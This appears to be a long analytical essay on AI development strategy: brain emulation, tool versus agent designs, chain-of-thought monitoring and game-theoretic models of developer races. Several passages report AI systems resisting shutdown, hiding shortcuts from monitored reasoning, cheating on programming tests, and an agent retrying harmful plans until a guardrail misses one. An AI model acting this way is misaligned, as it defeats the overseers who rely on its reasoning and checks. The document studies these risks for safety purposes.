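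A push for brain emulation also makes sense only if emulation and advanced AI are likely to arrive at about the same time, since otherwise it won't change which comes first. That no longer looks likely. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram also falls far short of an emulation, because it omits much of what determines how strongly each neuron affects the others. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Such an AI might speed up brain scanning enormously, but advanced AI would already have arrived before emulation.

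### Making people more intelligent first

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers could align a superintelligence. They suggest using the time gained by their proposed ban to make some people much more intelligent before anyone builds one. Such people might be able to solve the problem, or at least recognise when a plan won't work.

Enhanced humans have some safety advantages over emulations. They would grow up among other people, and nobody could quickly make many copies of one. But they could be selfish or reckless, and without a ban they might speed up AI capabilities as much as safety.

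The available methods of raising human intelligence are weak. Parents using in vitro fertilisation can choose among their embryos by genetic score, and companies already sell this service. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues estimated that picking the embryo with the highest score for intelligence would add only about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better genetic data should increase the gain, but a large jump would probably require editing many genes at once, which nobody knows how to do safely. Brain implants have let paralysed people control computers, but they haven't made healthy people more intelligent.

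Time is an even bigger obstacle. A child conceived in 2027 would be about 25 in 2053, so the ban would have to last nearly 30 years even if a powerful method existed today. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, a 30-year wait lowers humanity's chance of survival by about three percentage points. If the AI risk is 30%, the enhanced researchers would offset this by reducing it to just under 28%. The plan therefore looks good if future generations count and governments can enforce the ban. It looks much worse on the person-affecting view, because about 1.9 billion people would die in 30 years at the current rate.

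### Agents, services and tools

Because machine learning is so far ahead, most of the remaining choices are about what kind of system to build with it. Bengio and colleagues define an agent as something that observes its environment and acts on it to achieve goals. Someone could tell a general agent to increase a company's sales, for example, and let it choose its own steps for weeks. Such an agent could be dangerous because almost any goal is easier to achieve if it keeps running and gains more resources. It could therefore resist being switched off even if nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

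The engineer Eric Drexler described an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task and limited time and computing power. To develop a drug, one service might propose molecules, another might predict which are toxic, and a person would decide which to test. No service would need goals beyond its own task, and separate systems could check one another's work. Drexler thought services could also automate AI research, so recursive self-improvement wouldn't require a self-improving agent.

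His picture has turned out partly right. AI companies do divide large jobs among many short-lived copies of a model. But the copies usually come from one general model, so they may share flaws and miss the same mistakes. A set of services can also become an agent if one makes plans that the others carry out. To prevent this, people have to divide up the work and make the important decisions themselves.

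Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. He favours "tool AI", which lacks at least one of these. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. Under his proposal, society would keep most scientific and medical uses of AI but give up systems that could replace a human worker entirely. Generality is hard to remove from a model once it has learned from most of the internet, so in practice developers would often have to limit autonomy instead. Autonomy is the easiest of the three to add back, since a customer can write a short program that repeatedly prompts a chatbot for the next step and carries it out.

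Bengio and colleagues want to remove agency more thoroughly. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to explain what people say and do, not to imitate or please them. Because predictions can influence events, as an election forecast might, users could ask what would happen in a world where the system didn't exist.

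The claimed safety gain depends on a training objective whose single best solution is the correct probabilities given the data. More computing power should bring the system closer to this solution, whereas Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception with more training compute. However, the guarantee holds fully only with unlimited computing power. Real systems would have to approximate this solution, and nobody has shown that a frontier-scale approximation would keep the safety properties.

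A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. This would let companies keep much of agents' usefulness, but the guardrail would have to withstand an agent that looks for its mistakes. Suppose the guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions, independently each time. An agent that tried 200 versions of a harmful plan would have an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Operators should therefore shut an agent down after a few blocked attempts.

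Bengio and colleagues admit that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent just by asking it how to achieve a goal, following its advice and telling it what happened. Scientist AI is meant to prevent accidents, so stopping deliberate misuse would still require security and laws.

All these designs face the objection that markets favour agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents are more useful because they don't wait for people, and that they learn better because they can choose which information to gather. As an invented example, if a tool needs a person to spend three minutes approving each of 20 steps in a job, and an agent needs only a six-minute check at the end, one employee can complete ten times as many jobs with the agent. Bengio and colleagues themselves expect commercial and military competition to select for autonomous systems.

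The objection is strong for routine office work, where supervision is a large part of the cost. It is weaker for medical research, where clinical trials take years and an hour of human review makes little difference. AI research is the most important case, because it determines how fast everything else advances. In the TasteVal test, the best model used experiments more efficiently than the experts even though a separate agent wrote the code, so dividing the work doesn't always ruin performance. But a company that also required human approval for each experiment would lose much of the speed.

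### Readable or hidden reasoning

Developers also have to choose whether a model's reasoning stays readable. Today's models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Another program can read these steps and warn people if the model is planning something harmful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks such monitoring would probably have caught its agents' activity in the Hugging Face hacking incident if it had been running.

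*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. Models often write down their intentions even when they don't need to, and on hard enough tasks they have to write out their reasoning. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes something down and reads it back, so any long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text.

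A monitor could still miss harmful behavior. A harmful act may need little reasoning, and a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues also warned that developers could lose the ability to monitor reasoning if they train models to produce reasoning that looks good, or adopt new designs that let models reason without text. They advised developers to consider this risk before adopting a new design, and perhaps to use an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training.

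Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-authored the paper. A year later, he defended a model that seems to have moved in the direction the paper warned about. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a news report that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", which sends information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. This gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, but it also lets the model do more reasoning that it doesn't write down. Pachocki didn't deny the report, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

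His reply refers to something researchers can measure. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a way to calculate an upper limit on how much step-by-step computation a model can do without readable text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) develops a version of this measure that treats natural language as the readable part, and argues that such a number is easier to determine than monitorability, which depends on the tasks and prompts that testers choose.

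But Pachocki's figure is only a limit, and a better-trained model can do more within it. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI itself found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in Astra, and that the model can do a much wider range of tasks without writing anything down. So the loss of monitorability could be serious even if Pachocki's figure is correct.

OpenAI says that preserving monitorability is a core goal and that it has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Astra could evade the company's monitors, but mostly in tests that told it to, and it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules overall. These findings are only partly reassuring, because good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when it is harder to see why the model behaved well.

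The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind also found that, after allowing for length, Argon had no more control over what it wrote in its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a lenient standard, however, because it has more of this control than any other current model, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Cheng adds that nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the test didn't exist yet.

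Changing a model's design doesn't always hide its reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examined a model that refines a whole passage of text at once instead of writing it word by word. The paper concluded that this model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warned that other designs or training methods might not.

Training can hide a model's reasoning even when its design stays the same. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task properly) also affected the model's written reasoning. By the end, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts had become 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from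 11.2% to 36.4%, so a monitor that relied on the model mentioning them would eventually have missed more than a third.

In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in the other run, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. Developers may still be tempted to penalise what models write in their reasoning, because doing so makes a model look more honest.

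Some of this damage is reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues rewarded models for written reasoning that makes their final output easier to predict (*Monitorability Is Trainable*, 2026). They had shortened one model's reasoning to save money, which made it harder to monitor. On one set of science questions, their method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the savings. In a smaller model that had learned to hide cheating on programming tests, the method raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, with few extra false alarms.

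These results suggest that developers can keep a model's reasoning readable without giving up much. But the monitor still missed most of the cheating in the second experiment. The method also rewards a model for putting useful information into its text, so it may help less with a model whose design lets it complete dangerous tasks without writing anything.

### Whether the choice is still open

Investing in one route makes it harder to switch to another. The usual example is the light-water nuclear reactor, which the US Navy adopted for submarines in the 1950s. Companies then built civilian versions and gained experience with each new plant, while rival designs that might have been better fell behind. If every doubling of experience cuts a technology's cost by 20%, ten doublings reduce it to about a ninth of the original. A new rival that is equally good in principle would then start out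 about nine times as expensive.

By this reasoning, emulation has little chance of overtaking machine learning unless a ban halts AI development for decades. The choice between agents and tools is more open, because both can use the same model, chips and data centres. A company can remove a model's internet access in a day, but giving up the revenue from agents is much harder once customers have reorganised their work around them. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend working on quick, partial safeguards and more ambitious designs at the same time, so that something better is ready whenever AGI arrives.

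Whether to keep a model's reasoning readable may be the choice developers have to make soonest. They can reconsider a model's design with each generation, but once they have built their software and prices around hidden reasoning, returning to readable reasoning would make the product weaker or more expensive. OpenAI disclosed Astra's reduced monitorability, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational damage may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. They want developers to publish regular measurements of monitorability, partly because each developer may be unwilling to keep reasoning readable without knowing that its competitors will do the same.

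## How competition between developers lowers safety

The same worry about competitors applies to any precaution that takes time or money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents it as a short mathematical model, which later researchers have extended in several ways.

### A race for a single prize

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

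A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team has to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning would be worth slightly less than s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore accepts defeat as long as

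s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or at 1 if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 1, its AI has a 20% chance of being safe. If e is 0.5, the chance is 40%. The second team could then win by cutting its own safety to 20%, but winning would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win.

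The leading team's precautions depend on the size of its lead rather than its ability, so two teams that are exactly level take none, however capable they are.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, so all n teams choose the same safety level s. They assume that capabilities range evenly from 0 to µ, so a large µ means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and that victory is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by d/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s is µ/(en).

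If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks.

The table gives the chance of disaster according to these formulas. The first row is a baseline, and each later row differs from it only in the change listed.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
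|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Half the enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill matters twice as much | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Skill matters half as much | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill and enmity both halved | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Reducing enmity between teams or increasing the role of skill either makes the race safer or makes no difference, because teams gain less by cutting corners. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When everyone knows all the capabilities, this is because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams and µ measures how much skill matters. In the baseline race, the gap falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

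Adding teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. If µ is 4 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because none of them can tell that it is weak or that a rival is close. In most of the table, they are least safe when they know every team's capability, although the last row shows that this can reverse when both enmity and the role of skill are low.

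### Luck and knowledge of rivals

The danger of knowledge depends partly on the assumption that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the model. A team whose score is ahead by k wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mk))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. As m grows, this version turns back into the original model, and the leader again chooses safety equal to its lead divided by e.

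More luck generally makes the race safer, since a team that cuts corners can no longer be sure of winning. Luck also changes how information affects safety. Teams that learn about each other may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and drop their precautions. The second effect is stronger only in very decisive races. In the main comparison by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m, which measures decisiveness, is above about 6, and safer below that.

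In theory, learning about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up, and the Cold War offers an example of each. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. Better information would probably have slowed the American build-up. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, spurred on a satellite programme that American leaders had allowed to drift, because it showed them that the race was close. Both examples fit the theory, but other causes were also at work, and neither shows how decisive a race for superintelligence would be.

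### Races without a finish line

A single prize for the winner is a strong assumption. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Being first may also bring little advantage, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In the basic model, a less valuable victory has the same effect as lower enmity, because losing is less bad. But companies in a perpetual race would still have a reason to hurry if leading brought moderate benefits and the gap between companies was small.

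Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out when two profit-seeking firms in such a race would restrain themselves. In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed share, g, of that maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time.

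A firm at full speed raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If the yearly danger beyond the safe level is a constant λ, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

The first cutoff for λ is the growth that both firms give up if they slow down together to the pace of safety. If λ is below it, firms that start level at the safe limit won't keep to that pace for ever, because the danger is too small to justify the lost growth. The second cutoff is the growth that a leader gives up from its own progress if it slows down alone. If λ is above it, a leader prefers to slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent all-out racing is no longer stable. Between the cutoffs, the firms can end up either racing permanently or keeping to the pace of safety. Both would earn more by keeping to that pace, but each will race if it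 expects the other to.

As an invented example, suppose that α is 30% a year, β is 25%, and safety knowledge advances at half speed. Firms race if the yearly danger is below 2.5%, and only pacing is stable if it is above 15%. Between those levels, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

This is more hopeful than the basic model, but it assumes that both firms know how large the danger is. If they believe it is 2% when it is 20%, they will race. Restraint also has to start early enough. When capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader in this model never stops racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much and would leave it exposed to the danger anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries, likewise argues that self-interest could push rivals towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

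Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's internal AI models stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build up a lead before its rival notices, so it has more to gain from cheating. The finding that knowledge is dangerous comes from the basic model, in which each team makes one decision, and learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and the threat of this deters both. AI companies release new models every few months, so their present situation is closer to the one Fudenberg and Koh describe. The basic model could still apply to a final sprint, if companies came to believe that whoever reached superintelligence first would win for good.

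### When a company bears only part of the harm

The basic model treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, but a team deciding how much risk to take ignores the harm to the others. It also leaves out everyone who isn't in the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much this matters compared with the desire to win. In his model, a catastrophe destroys the future profits of all N labs, but each lab counts only its own loss. It accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated danger by at least

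Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. A one-year head start then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. For three labs, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from competition for the market. Under a rule that bound all three labs and maximised their joint profits, the delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.25%.

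The table shows what this does to the period that Gan's earlier model covered, which ends when AI beats top experts at almost everything.

| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with no market reward for speed | 55 months | 12% |
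| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are again assumptions. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and he chose κ to produce that share. So the model can't prove that the contest for the market drives real companies.

It does show how the two causes strengthen each other. Labs that ignored harm to their rivals but had no market to win would put 0.33% of their computing power into capability research. Labs that competed for the market but counted all the harm from their own work would put in 3.1%. With both causes, the share would be 50%, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much for the same commercial gain.

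*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the number of firms passes a critical level, they can race even when they expect to lose by it. Suppose winning is worth 20 to a firm, a catastrophe costs every firm 10, and four equal firms are racing with a 40% chance of catastrophe. Each firm expects 0.6 × 20/4 − 0.4 × 10, or −1. If it dropped out and the danger stayed the same, it would expect −4, because, as Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part. So each firm keeps racing, although all four would be better off if nobody raced. This could be why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it.

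In the same model, when there are only a few firms, giving each of them more resources brings AGI sooner but can also make it safer, because they can put more into both speed and safety. This suggests that the two do not always trade off one for one.

Competition can also make firms too cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two firms with similar technology that can either release it now or test it first. If one releases it, the other finds out whether it is safe without taking the risk. When testing before release is unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to go first, even if they would earn more in total by both releasing early. However, in this model a firm can stop further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product, which is realistic for a faulty medical chatbot but probably not for a superintelligence that has escaped its developers' control.

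### Whether leaders or laggards take the risks

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a closer race can be more or less dangerous when countries can wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the country that is behind has little chance of winning, that country holds back unless it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the country that is behind is fairly capable, it may gamble on an unsafe version because that is its best hope of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. In the basic model with public information, by contrast, a close race is always the most dangerous kind.

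*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way. In its laboratory game, participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also reacted to what their opponent had just done, so one player's risk-taking could prompt the other's. The effect could be much larger or smaller in real companies, because a chief executive has much more at stake than the participants did and answers to lawyers and a board.

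The effect of competition on safety also depends on who a disaster would harm. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race in which unsafe development endangers only the company that chooses it. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, for nine rounds on average. The unsafe option always earns more in that round, but each use adds to the chance that the company loses everything it has earned. A company in this race has no reason to fear its rival's recklessness and might even welcome it. Some AI failures are like this, such as a product so unreliable that customers leave. But a loss of control over superintelligence would hurt everyone, so a company's own caution would not protect it from a careless rival.

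These differences affect who needs reassurance. If the main danger is a leader with a small lead, it helps to make the leader feel secure. If the main danger is a desperate laggard, a bigger lead could make things worse, and giving the laggard a share of the benefits would be better because it lowers e.

### The race to the top

A company can benefit from making its products safer. Customers may pay more for a product they trust, and a company that harms people can face lawsuits, new regulations and lasting damage to its reputation. Askell and colleagues think AI companies have these incentives, but that they are weaker than in other industries. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is. Some of the people it could harm aren't customers, just as faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who bought the car.

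Dario Amodei thinks a company can strengthen these rewards by setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its responsible practices attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to copy those practices. When new recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has seen similar effects with customers and the media.

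A small change to the basic model shows how much this could help. Suppose rewards from customers and recruits make up for a share b of the speed that precautions cost. The leader can then afford a safety level of

Δ / (e(1 − b))

With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 1, rewards that cover half the cost would double the leader's safety from 20% to 40%. If they covered at least 80%, the leader could be completely safe.

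But a company that joins the race in order to improve it also adds a competitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws others into both races. In the example, if Anthropic's presence cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety would fall back to 20% and the benefit would disappear. Amodei acknowledges a tension, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

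Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic needs to lead, given the claim that its strategy also works to some extent when it is behind. His deeper objection is that even the industry's best practices are far from good enough, so getting every company to adopt them isn't worth a faster race. He also suspects that some job candidates mention a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

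Some evidence supports Amodei's view. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out which safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. Governments were also pressing companies to publish safety policies then, so imitation wasn't the only cause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have since served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

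A race to the top probably works best for practices that outsiders can see and that don't slow a company down much. A recruit can check whether a company has published a safety policy, but not whether it would stop training a dangerous model. Hostility between competitors also limits a race to the top. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a company that believes this will be reluctant to adopt any practice that could let a Chinese rival overtake it.

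Published safety methods may also do less good than they seem to, because companies can use the extra safety to go faster. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and find that it can weaken or reverse the benefit of a safer technology. In Gan's model, this effect is moderate. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their old speed, but racing labs speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

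### Safety commitments under pressure

Competition has already changed what companies promise. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change publicly and would first check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

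The same month, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of new models from months to days. Her sources, who included people involved in the testing, blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts could be true, since automated tests are faster but may miss problems that a person would find only after weeks of using a model.

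Anthropic is the clearest example. On 24 February 2026, it dropped the promise in its original policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

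Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. In the basic model, whether this happens depends on who is left in the race. Suppose one team leads another by 0.2 and e is 1. Without a promise, the leader would choose 20% safety. If it promises 60%, the second team can win with just under 40%, so the leader loses the race but the winning AI is about twice as safe. If there is also a third team 0.1 behind the second, the second team has to cut its safety to 10% to beat it, and the winning AI is less safe than it would have been without the promise. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest if its rivals are closely matched with one another. The model leaves out Anthropic's other argument, that a company that fell behind could no longer do useful safety research.

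Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, since the promise might have cost it billions of dollars. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regrets that the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but thinks it was better to say so openly than to break them quietly later. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

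This is good evidence that competition affects developers' promises, but weaker evidence that it lowers safety. Nobody has shown how much more dangerous any model became as a result, and executives may blame competitors for changes they wanted to make anyway. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Since the autumn of 2026 it has also worked with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, without waiting for its rivals to agree. That is a real concession, but it reduces a company's lead much less than a pause in training would.

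## What a lead over rivals can buy, and what threatens it

A pause in training uses up a company's lead, but some people think the purpose of a lead is to make such a pause possible. Under this strategy, a careful developer gets ahead of its rivals, then stops improving its system for as long as it can without losing first place. Its researchers use the time to make the system safer.

How much this achieves depends on how fast safety work progresses at the end. The table shows how a 20% risk declines if safety work reduces it at a constant continuous rate.

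| Lead spent on safety | 10% a year | 50% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19.5% | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| 6 months | 19.0% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| 1 year | 18.1% | 12.1% | 7.4% |
| 2 years | 16.4% | 7.4% | 2.7% |

If safety work reduces risk at a rate of 10% a year, a six-month lead makes almost no difference. Under Bostrom's assumptions about the period just after AGI arrives, when safety work goes fastest, six months would cut the risk from 20% to about 13%. But even at a rate of 100% a year, cutting the risk from 20% to 1% would take three years.

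A developer can also use up its lead gradually. If it is eight months ahead, it can stop for eight months or work at half speed for 16 before its rival catches up. Either way, it gives up eight months of its own progress.

A lead can also allow a developer to use safety measures that reduce an AI's performance. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer well ahead of its rivals could use it without being overtaken.

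None of this makes the rival's system safer. If the leader launches at a 12% risk and the rival then launches at 20%, the chance that both launches go well is about 70%. The strategy therefore works much better if the first safe superintelligence can prevent others from launching dangerous systems, but that ability would give whoever controls it enormous power.

### How far ahead the United States is

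A company can slow down to work on safety only by as much as its lead over its closest rival if it wants to stay ahead, and an American company's closest rival is often another American company. The United States' lead over China becomes useful for safety if American companies slow down together.

On an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. Digital Today reports that CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas, and that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

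Some other measures show hardly any gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). The index compared Arena scores (Rogelberg, 2026), which come from users voting for the better of two answers, so they may miss differences on long or specialised tasks that users can't easily judge. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026).

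Percentages like these are hard to interpret. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found a gap of 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the method. A small percentage can also represent many months of work if scores are rising slowly.

The gap is also hard to measure in months because companies release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to deal with this. Suppose a Chinese model scores 145 in June, and the best American models scored 140 in January and 150 in April. Comparing the Chinese model with the April model gives a gap of two months, which is too short, while using the January model gives five months, which is too long. A line drawn through the American scores gives three and a half months, and scaling01 prefers this kind of estimate.

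More recent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July, was well below the newest frontier models at hacking. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

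Four to nine months seems a reasonable estimate of the lead in released models. The gap between companies' internal models could be larger or smaller, and it matters more for a race to automate AI research. If AI sped up Chinese research as much as it seems to have sped up Anthropic's, a seven-month lead would last only about four months.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, concludes that the US lead over China is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He favours an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing.

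### Theft, distillation and openness

The quickest way to lose a lead is through theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A thief still needs chips and expertise to build the next model, but may be able to use the stolen one to help. Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt in *The Manhattan Trap* that any security would be perfect, since even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They add that very strict security could put off talented researchers, and that moving everything to one guarded site would make the project easier to destroy.

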